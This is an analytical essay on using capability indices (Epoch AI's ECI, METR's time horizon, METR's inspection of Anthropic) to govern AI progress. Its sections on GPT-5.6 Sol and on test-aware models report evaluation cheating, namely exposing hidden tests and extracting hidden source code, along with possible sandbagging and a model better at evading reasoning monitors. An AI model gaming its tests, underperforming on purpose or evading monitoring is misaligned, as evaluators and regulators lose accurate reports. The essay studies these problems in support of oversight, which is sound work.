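Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the ECI with three other measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each of the four, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well they predicted later results. On every measure except the WeirdML index, a pair of straight lines fit best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two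 to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data show a speed-up but not its exact form.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers. These measures are not all independent, because the mathematics index uses benchmarks that also feed into the ECI.

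Critics argue that part of the measured speed-up could come from new tests, if researchers started using reasoning tests just as laboratories started building reasoning models. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. These benchmarks' slopes are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The evidence is only suggestive, and it would be strange if reasoning models had brought no real acceleration. But it casts doubt on the size of the acceleration, which a rule about the pace of progress would depend on.

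### How soon a sudden speed-up would show

Analysts found the 2024 break using more than a year of later data, but an alarm has to detect a break as it happens. To test the index as an alarm, Ho and colleagues simulated capabilities that grew steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. They gave each simulated model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, added noise, and estimated the capabilities from the scores alone. They then fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the record-setting models. The alarm went off if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a chosen ratio.

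With a realistic amount of noise, the alarm detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months if it affected all models, and took longer if it affected only a quarter of them. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it eightfold made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, the alarm detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

Two or three months would be fast enough for the two laboratories in the earlier example, whose agreement could survive a six-month delay. But in simulations without any speed-up, the alarm still went off 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real doubling had a 10% chance of happening in the period under review, and the alarm caught 90% of real doublings, then with a 38% false-alarm rate about four in five alarms would be false.

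The alarm did no better on real data. Ho and colleagues found the 2024 break, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, but their threshold was a doubling, so the alarm would have missed the one clear speed-up in the data. A lower threshold would have caught it but would also have produced even more false alarms. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and not as proof, which seems right. An alarm would be reasonable grounds for a government to ask laboratories for internal records, but not to fine them.

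The simulation also generously assumed about 60 new models a year, all open to testing. If laboratories released fewer models, or kept their best ones for internal research, outsiders would have fewer data points for estimating the trend just when they needed more.

### Are all points the same size?

Measuring progress in points per year assumes that going from 130 to 140 is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160. Benchmark results can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on how the statistician converts scores into capabilities.

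The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is a scale of this kind. It ranks minerals by which can scratch which, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. The order is reliable, but the even spacing is misleading, because laboratory measurements show that corundum is about twice as hard as topaz and diamond is nearly four times as hard as corundum.

The distances between models on the ECI depend on the logistic curve it uses to relate capability to benchmark scores. The ECI assumes that a model gains as much capability in rising from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as in rising from 50% to 73%. Another curve would space the models differently. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well. The method also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape and differs only in how it is shifted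 and stretched. Without that assumption, the benchmark scores would determine little more than the order of the models.

Even a perfect measure of success on tests would not measure what people care about. If a model goes from solving half of a set of research tasks to solving 87% of them, the improvement might be a modest convenience, or it might be enough that a laboratory no longer needs people to supervise the work. The choice of units can also make the same progress look unremarkable or alarming. Frontier models' ECI scores have risen roughly linearly over time, while their time horizons have doubled every few months, because ECI scores behave roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon.

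Epoch AI replies that the scale is linear in the sense that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, and accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. It is right to accept this, but saying that equal gains should be equally impressive restates the assumption that the scale is linear without supporting it.

A better reply is that many decisions depend only on how models rank. A rule that developers must test any model above 165 points works even if the points are not equal in size, as long as more dangerous models usually score higher. A smooth change of scale also cannot turn steady progress into a sharp bend at a particular date, so a sharp bend suggests that something really changed, although the 2024 dispute shows that it might be the tests. Finally, a measure can be useful as an agreed convention, as "standard displacement"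 was in the naval treaties. It did not measure fighting strength, but every navy could apply it.

The objection remains serious for any rule that limits the speed of AI progress. Unless someone can show that a 7-point gain next year will mean the same as one this year, a limit of 7 points a year has no fixed meaning, however precisely everyone measures the index.

### A limit in points per year

Such a limit is attractive because it covers gains from better algorithms, which a cap on training compute leaves out. Ho and colleagues used the index to separate the effects of algorithms and compute. They measured how much capability rose with compute alone within families of models, such as Meta's Llama series, in which the developer used the same training methods at different sizes. They attributed the gains that compute did not explain to better methods.

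Converted into ECI points, their estimates imply that ten times as much training compute adds about 9 points, and that better methods add about 7 points a year with no extra compute. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, faster than most of the estimates behind the erosion of legal thresholds, but this is very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, the estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, which corresponds to between 2 and 12 points a year.

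Suppose developers agree that the frontier may rise by no more than 7 points a year, about half its recent pace. On the central estimate, better methods alone would add 7 points, so nobody could increase training compute. If better methods instead add 12 points a year, developers would have to cut the compute in their largest training runs by about 70% every year to comply. A limit that sounds like a moderate slowdown might therefore require developers to freeze training compute or cut it steeply every year, and they would not know which when they signed the agreement.

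Measurement error is another difficulty, because recent frontier scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way. If the errors in two scores are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 4.5 points, so a true frontier rise of 7 points in a year could be measured as anything from 2.5 to 11.5. Models that take the same tests probably share some of their errors, which would narrow the range. Averaging over two or three years would narrow it further, but by then the parties might have lost the time that the limit was meant to give them.

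Capability also rises in jumps. The frontier rose by 6 points between September and December 2024, when OpenAI followed o1-mini with o1. Developers learn a model's ECI score only by testing it, after they have paid for most of the training. They could test unfinished versions and stop early, but post-training can then add several points at once.

A model's score also depends on how long it is allowed to reason. In Epoch AI's early table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with a large allowance for it, a difference equal to more than three months of progress at the current pace. A limit based on the index would have to specify how much computing testers may use for each answer, and the resulting score would be a poor guide to what the model could do for a user who used more.

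Finally, a limit on each developer's yearly gain would hold back those who are catching up. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3, about 5 points below the record. To catch up within a year, Moonshot would have to improve faster than the leader, even though this would not advance the frontier. A shared ceiling that rises on a schedule avoids this problem, but like any common limit, it would tend to bring rivals to the same level.

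A cap on ECI scores with a generous margin looks more workable than a limit on how fast scores can rise. Developers whose models came within 3 or 4 points of the cap would have to let outsiders examine those models more closely, and the findings would determine whether the developers had to stop.

### One number for several abilities

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model. This is true to a surprising extent, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounts for about 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

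The gaps between models' actual scores and the scores predicted from their overall capability follow patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues report that Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for the smallest number of underlying factors that could explain the scores, and found that two explained most of the variation. The larger factor was roughly the general capability that the ECI measures. He named the other "Claudiness" because models with a lot of it are good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

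Comparing models with people makes the problem worse. Almost anyone can solve abstract visual puzzles that many models fail, while most people do little better than chance on science questions that models answer easily, so no single ranking fits both results. Researchers have therefore rebuilt the index with four separate abilities and included human test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Their version predicts scores far better than a single scale does. The results below are as of late August 2026.

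| Ability | How frontier models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group, including experts |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Long practical tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, since nobody has run them on current models |

These tests reward broad recall, so the first row does not show that the models do better science than scientists. The data are also sparse, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. The analysis settled on one set of four abilities only after the researchers built in the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that newer models in a family tend to be better than older ones. Even then, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently.

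Governance needs to track which abilities are improving, because different dangers depend on different abilities. A model could gain about 10 points on the ECI by becoming a much better programmer while its knowledge of biology didn't improve, or the other way round. Epoch AI partly addresses this with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills. According to Epoch AI, the cyber index includes benchmarks that the general one leaves out. It would be a better trigger for cybersecurity tests than the general index, although it is noisier because it uses fewer results.

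### Gaming, faulty questions and saturation

Developers have an incentive to make their models look good on benchmarks, and they can do so by training on similar questions, letting the test questions get into the training data, or reporting only favourable results. Epoch AI limits selective reporting by running some tests itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores. It cannot prevent developers from training towards a test, and it acknowledges that the index may overrate models whose developers do this. There is some evidence that the problem is worse among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. China's leading developers release many open-weight models, so the index could make Chinese laboratories look closer to American ones than they are.

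To try to measure the effect, Ho and colleagues sorted recent benchmarks by whether a leading laboratory had published a result on them, then estimated every model's capability from each group. The estimates were about 3 points higher for the benchmarks with published results, which is equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap of similar size, so the difference may be due to chance. But with only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the test could easily miss a real effect. The test also did not examine what would happen under a limit, when developers would want lower scores. A laboratory could then train a model to fail certain questions, or keep it off enough benchmarks to avoid getting a score.

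Many benchmarks contain errors. The Decoder reports, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, that OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. That is about one in six of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a flawless programmer might score no more than 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In June 2026, Epoch AI's update to its own math benchmark, FrontierMath, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

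Faulty benchmark problems distort the index because the formula assumes that a good enough model can score 100%. If scores stop at 84%, the fit treats the faulty problems as very hard and cannot distinguish a model that has just reached that ceiling from one far beyond it.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof", but it keeps working after individual benchmarks become too easy only if somebody keeps making harder ones. FrontierMath's hardest tier was meant to stay difficult, and the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on the corrected version and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

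Near the top of a benchmark's scale, a small difference in score implies a large difference in capability. On a benchmark with the slope used earlier, the gap between 97% and 99% is worth about 6 points, or five months of progress, and a couple of badly written questions could account for it. On new benchmarks, most models fail nearly all the questions, and Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result. The index is most accurate in the middle of its range, but governments need it most at the frontier, where benchmarks are either nearly saturated or very new.

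### Who runs the index

Epoch AI runs the index, publishes the code, and states that it holds full rights to the index. It also states that Google DeepMind paid for the Rosetta Stone paper and that researchers from Google DeepMind's safety team helped write it. Google DeepMind also commissioned a report from Epoch AI on the future of AI. There is no sign that this money has biased the scores, and the open code makes that harder to do. But a company whose models appear in the ranking helped pay for the method behind it, and a rival might reasonably object to that if the ranking had legal consequences.

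Controlling the list of benchmarks would matter more than controlling the code. As Ho and colleagues point out, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight without adding any questions. Adding difficult coding tests favours laboratories that specialise in coding. An agreement would therefore need either a fixed list or a procedure for changing it that no single party controls. It would also need some questions that no developer has seen.

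Using the index for governance would also require access to unreleased models. Epoch AI can score only models that it or someone else can test, so the public index omits those that laboratories keep for internal use. Anthropic, however, maintains an internal version of the index that includes its own unreleased models.

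## METR's time horizon and the problem of cheating models

An ECI score has no natural unit, so a limit of 165 points means little to anyone who doesn't know the index. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead measures progress in hours of human work. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now compete over their scores. A horizon of one week also seems like something a law could refer to, but the figure comes from a fitted curve, and in June 2026 METR could not establish whether one model's horizon was 11 hours or over 270 hours.

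### From human timings to a horizon

METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, so that going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty. One way to write the curve is

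probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each of seven lengths.

| Human time | Successes out of 10 | Curve with h = 2 hours, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 8 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 5 | 50% |
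| 4 hours | 3 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 11% |

The curve fits these results closely. It crosses 50% at two hours and 80% at half an hour, which are the model's two horizons. When k is 1, the 80% horizon is always a quarter of the 50% horizon, but real curves can be flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about an eleventh as long.

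The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

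### The series and its doubling times

The first five rows of this table use figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last row comes from METR's May 2026 chart.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
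| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The confidence intervals are wide and have become wider. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the range is from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

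In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

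Estimates of the time horizon's doubling time differ by more than a factor of two. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The November update puts it at about 3.6 months. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, 8 if every four months, and 17 if every 89 days.

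The faster rates may not last. The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes them to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. It predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets, because this training can then grow no faster than the budgets.

Part of the variation comes from METR's own revisions. The 89-day figure would have been 109 days on METR's original tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on those tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger set that METR adopted in January. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a curve from fitting noise in the data too closely. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That is less than six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time, but it could move a model from just above a legal threshold to just below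 it.

### A rule set at one week

Suppose a law required outside inspection of any developer whose best model reached a time horizon of one work week (40 hours). A regulator who began preparing in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, would have forecast the following dates for the first model to reach that horizon.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
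|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (low end of the interval) | November 2027 | February 2027 | October 2026 |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | February 2027 | September 2026 | July 2026 |
| 66 hours (high end) | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |

GPT-6 Astra's arrival in September fits the central forecast with a four-month doubling time. This single match is weak evidence, especially since METR measured the two models on different tasks. The table shows that uncertainty about the starting point matters at least as much as the dispute about doubling times.

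The law would also have to define a week. If a court took it to mean all 168 hours rather than a 40-hour work week, the threshold would be about a month of full-time work, and at a four-month doubling time the duty would start about eight months later.

A cautious regulator could apply the rule to the top of the confidence interval. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been exempt, because the top of its interval, 350 minutes, is far below the 40-hour threshold. METR treated that model's horizon as one reason to consider it a low-risk improvement on earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 would have been covered, because its interval reaches 66 hours. This approach would impose some duties too early, but it would give developers a reason to help evaluators narrow the interval.

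### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results give a lower bound for its horizon but only a very weak upper bound. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its interval extends to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

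Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the tasks have run out only at the 50% level, and that plenty of room remains at 80%. This is useful, but few laboratories or regulators would be content with a threshold that METR could measure for only eight months. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, so at a four-month doubling time the 80% horizon would have taken another eight months to reach 16 hours.

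Longer tasks are expensive to time. If METR wanted three people to complete each of 20 week-long tasks, it would have to pay for 2,400 hours of skilled work, plus any failed attempts. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are therefore estimates. The measure depends more on expert guesses as models approach the task lengths most likely to be written into law.

A regulator would also need results for every important model. Evaluating a model takes METR at least one to two weeks and about 1,000 runs, and METR doesn't promise to cover every release. In August 2026, its chart still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

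### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, is the clearest case of a model the method could not measure. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses an approach the task prohibits. Sol's interim submissions sometimes contained code that revealed the hidden tests its final answer would face. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

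| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates to nearly seven working weeks, is about 24 times the lowest. At a four-month doubling time, that gap equals about 18 months of progress. Under a rule with a one-week threshold, Sol would be exempt if cheating counted as failure and covered otherwise.

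The scoring of a few runs can change the result substantially. In the worked example, suppose that the model cheated in six of its 70 runs, three on eight-hour tasks and three on 16-hour tasks, and that all six were scored as failures. If METR counted them as successes instead, the 50% horizon would rise from two hours to four. The 80% horizon would fall from about 30 minutes to about 22, because more success on long tasks flattens the fitted curve. Using an 80% threshold therefore doesn't solve the problem, since a model can get better at long tasks and appear to have become less capable.

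If METR counts cheating as failure, it assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and if it counts cheating as success, it assumes that the model could have. Leaving out the cheating runs avoids both assumptions, but Sol cheated on several of the most informative long tasks, so METR had little data where it needed them most. METR relied on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That was a sensible judgement, but the time horizon contributed little to it.

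METR's usual practice of counting cheating as failure makes sense while developers want high scores, because cheating then gains them nothing. Under a limit, a developer whose model cheated often would have less reason to correct this, because the failures would keep the model's score down. An evaluator enforcing a limit should close the loopholes and run the tasks again. If that is impossible, a high rate of cheating should prompt closer inspection. Evaluators would also need to give all models the same instructions, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

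Models before Sol also cheated. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many instances of cheating by GPT-5. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that GPT-5.4's horizon was 5.7 hours under the usual rules and 13 hours with exploits included, a much smaller gap than Sol's. That article is AI-generated and deserves less trust.

METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked those that relied on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

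### Tests that models recognise

Cheating tends to raise a model's score, while sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers it. If high scores led to restrictions, training could teach a model to sandbag without the developer intending it. A model that sandbags only in tests has to be able to distinguish them from ordinary use, but a model with that ability isn't necessarily sandbagging.

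Test awareness is now common in leading models. METR observed that Sol's written reasoning often referred to the evaluation itself. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Zvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the document at length. Zvi adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without mentioning this in its reasoning.

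There is much less evidence of sandbagging itself. In 2025, METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and Zvi worries that sandbagging might be the reason, but such a small drop could easily have another cause. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common sandbagging is, partly because successful sandbagging looks the same as inability. Reviewing a model's reasoning may also become less useful, since OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

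METR took some comfort from how obvious Sol's misbehaviour was, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also have caught something worse. If a later model appears to misbehave less, it may have improved or become better at avoiding detection. METR says that ordinary tests before release cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

A low-effort check is to compare a model's time horizon with its other scores. A model that gained ten ECI points without a longer horizon, for example, would deserve investigation. The check fails if a model underperforms on everything.

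### What an hour on the chart is worth

Marcus also complains that the chart covers only software work and that succeeding half the time is a low bar. METR accepts both facts but disputes their importance. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. METR reports similar exponential trends at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reply if the horizon is used to track the pace of progress, but not if a law specifies a fixed horizon, because a week-long horizon in software could correspond to minutes in another field.

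On reliability, METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks. The tasks would also have to be nearly perfect, because if 2% of them were marked incorrectly, even a flawless model would have no 99% horizon.

The human times are also open to challenge. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of them from leading universities. It concedes that its times are probably too long, since people who already know a project work faster than newcomers. If all the times are too long by the same factor, the horizons are wrong but their doubling time is right, though the error may not be uniform. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long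 Tasks* (2025) notes that time spent learning the code matters far more on short tasks. Ten minutes of reading triples the length of a five-minute repair but adds only 4% to a four-hour one, so the choice of when to start timing can change the trend.

*How to game the METR plot* makes the more radical criticism that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve METR assumes. Under that assumption, a model that solves a few more tasks is bound to get a horizon that is some multiple longer. This is largely right about the shape of the trend, but the curve doesn't determine how many months pass before a better model appears, so the chart would still show a stall in progress. The essay's other criticism, that developers train their models on similar tasks, is harder to answer.

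Real work inside the laboratories provides the most telling evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Logistic curves through these points give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That implies a doubling about every five months, close to METR's pace, but the October horizon is a small fraction of the working week that METR's tasks suggest.

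At 80% success, the gap is wider. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adjusts for ambiguous or impossible assignments and puts the horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such projections predict. These are the companies' own figures, and employees may hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, a regulator should not assume that a model with a one-week horizon can work unsupervised for a week.

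METR's new tasks are further evidence of this. METR asked models to design tests that its own researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few tasks of this kind to show much about how fast models are improving at them. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was borderline on the test-design task, while every model from a year earlier clearly fell short.

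### A horizon for one danger

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures a time horizon for cybersecurity alone. Like the cyber version of the ECI, this horizon is more useful than a general measure for decisions about hacking, but it can't summarise overall AI progress. A public body can also choose tests that suit its own decisions, and keep them secret from developers, without relying on a nonprofit's priorities.

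In a cybersecurity test, a model that breaks into the test environment to get an answer has failed the task as written, but it has shown an ability that the test is supposed to detect. A rule about cyber risk could reasonably count some of those runs as successes. In a test of ordinary programming, however, such runs are little evidence of whether the model can write the program.

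## METR's inspection of how fast Anthropic is improving its models

Outsiders who test released models learn about a laboratory's progress late and can't tell from the scores what caused it. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its progress much more closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because its researchers now work with AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of the argument.

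### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

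Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data METR saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of algorithms, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, although these left out the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to provide information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often and did some of the data collection and analysis, which made the access far more useful but also meant that employees of the company under inspection prepared part of the evidence.

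Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the inspection, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders can't work out this split from chip counts, and a developer that promised to slow down would need some evidence of this kind to be believed.

METR took no money from Anthropic but used its models for free. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Any inspector that works by invitation has this conflict of interest, even if its staff are honest.

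### Two years of progress in one

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, the ECI. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, and that the ECI depends more on progress in difficult mathematics.

METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

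The confidence interval covers noise in the scores but not the analyst's choices, such as which models to include. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternatives produce ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers, the most important of these alternatives, lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or that other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores the misleading ones. The published data don't show which explanation is right.

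Most of the METR staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement draws on everything METR's staff saw, including the redacted evidence. It applies only to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check, and METR is less certain how far the speed-up extends to vaguer work.

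Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate of the gain from Mythos was much lower than Anthropic's, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Those expectations make it less likely that confirmation bias explains METR's result. A large speed-up is surprising because research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so without faster growth in computing power, some other input must grow a great deal.

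uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, an unofficial German version of METR's summary, lists reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because the AECI favours tasks that a computer can mark, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because the AECI has at times risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing saturation, which makes its newest scores less reliable.

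### The models outsiders had not tested

Anthropic had already published lower estimates. In September, its system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

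Three of these models are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi points out that the public models' scores alone could also be explained by a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, with scores otherwise rising at the old rate. The unreleased models score too high to fit this explanation.

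But they don't rule out every version of a jump. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits METR's data quite well. The extra models also add less information than you'd expect from their number. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and differ from them by less than two points, which is about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same underlying models as those public ones. If so, the case for 1.9 over 1.7 depends heavily on one or two systems that nobody outside Anthropic and METR has examined.

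Unreleased models matter more to an index if laboratories start to hold models back for longer. A constant delay between training and release shifts the public trend later without changing its slope, but a growing delay makes the slope too shallow. Suppose a laboratory improves by 29 points in a year, up from 15 points a year. The table shows what outsiders would see if its release delay grew over that year.

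| Increase in the delay | Gain in public scores | Apparent pace, relative to the old one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 points | 1.9 |
| 1 month | 27 points | 1.7 |
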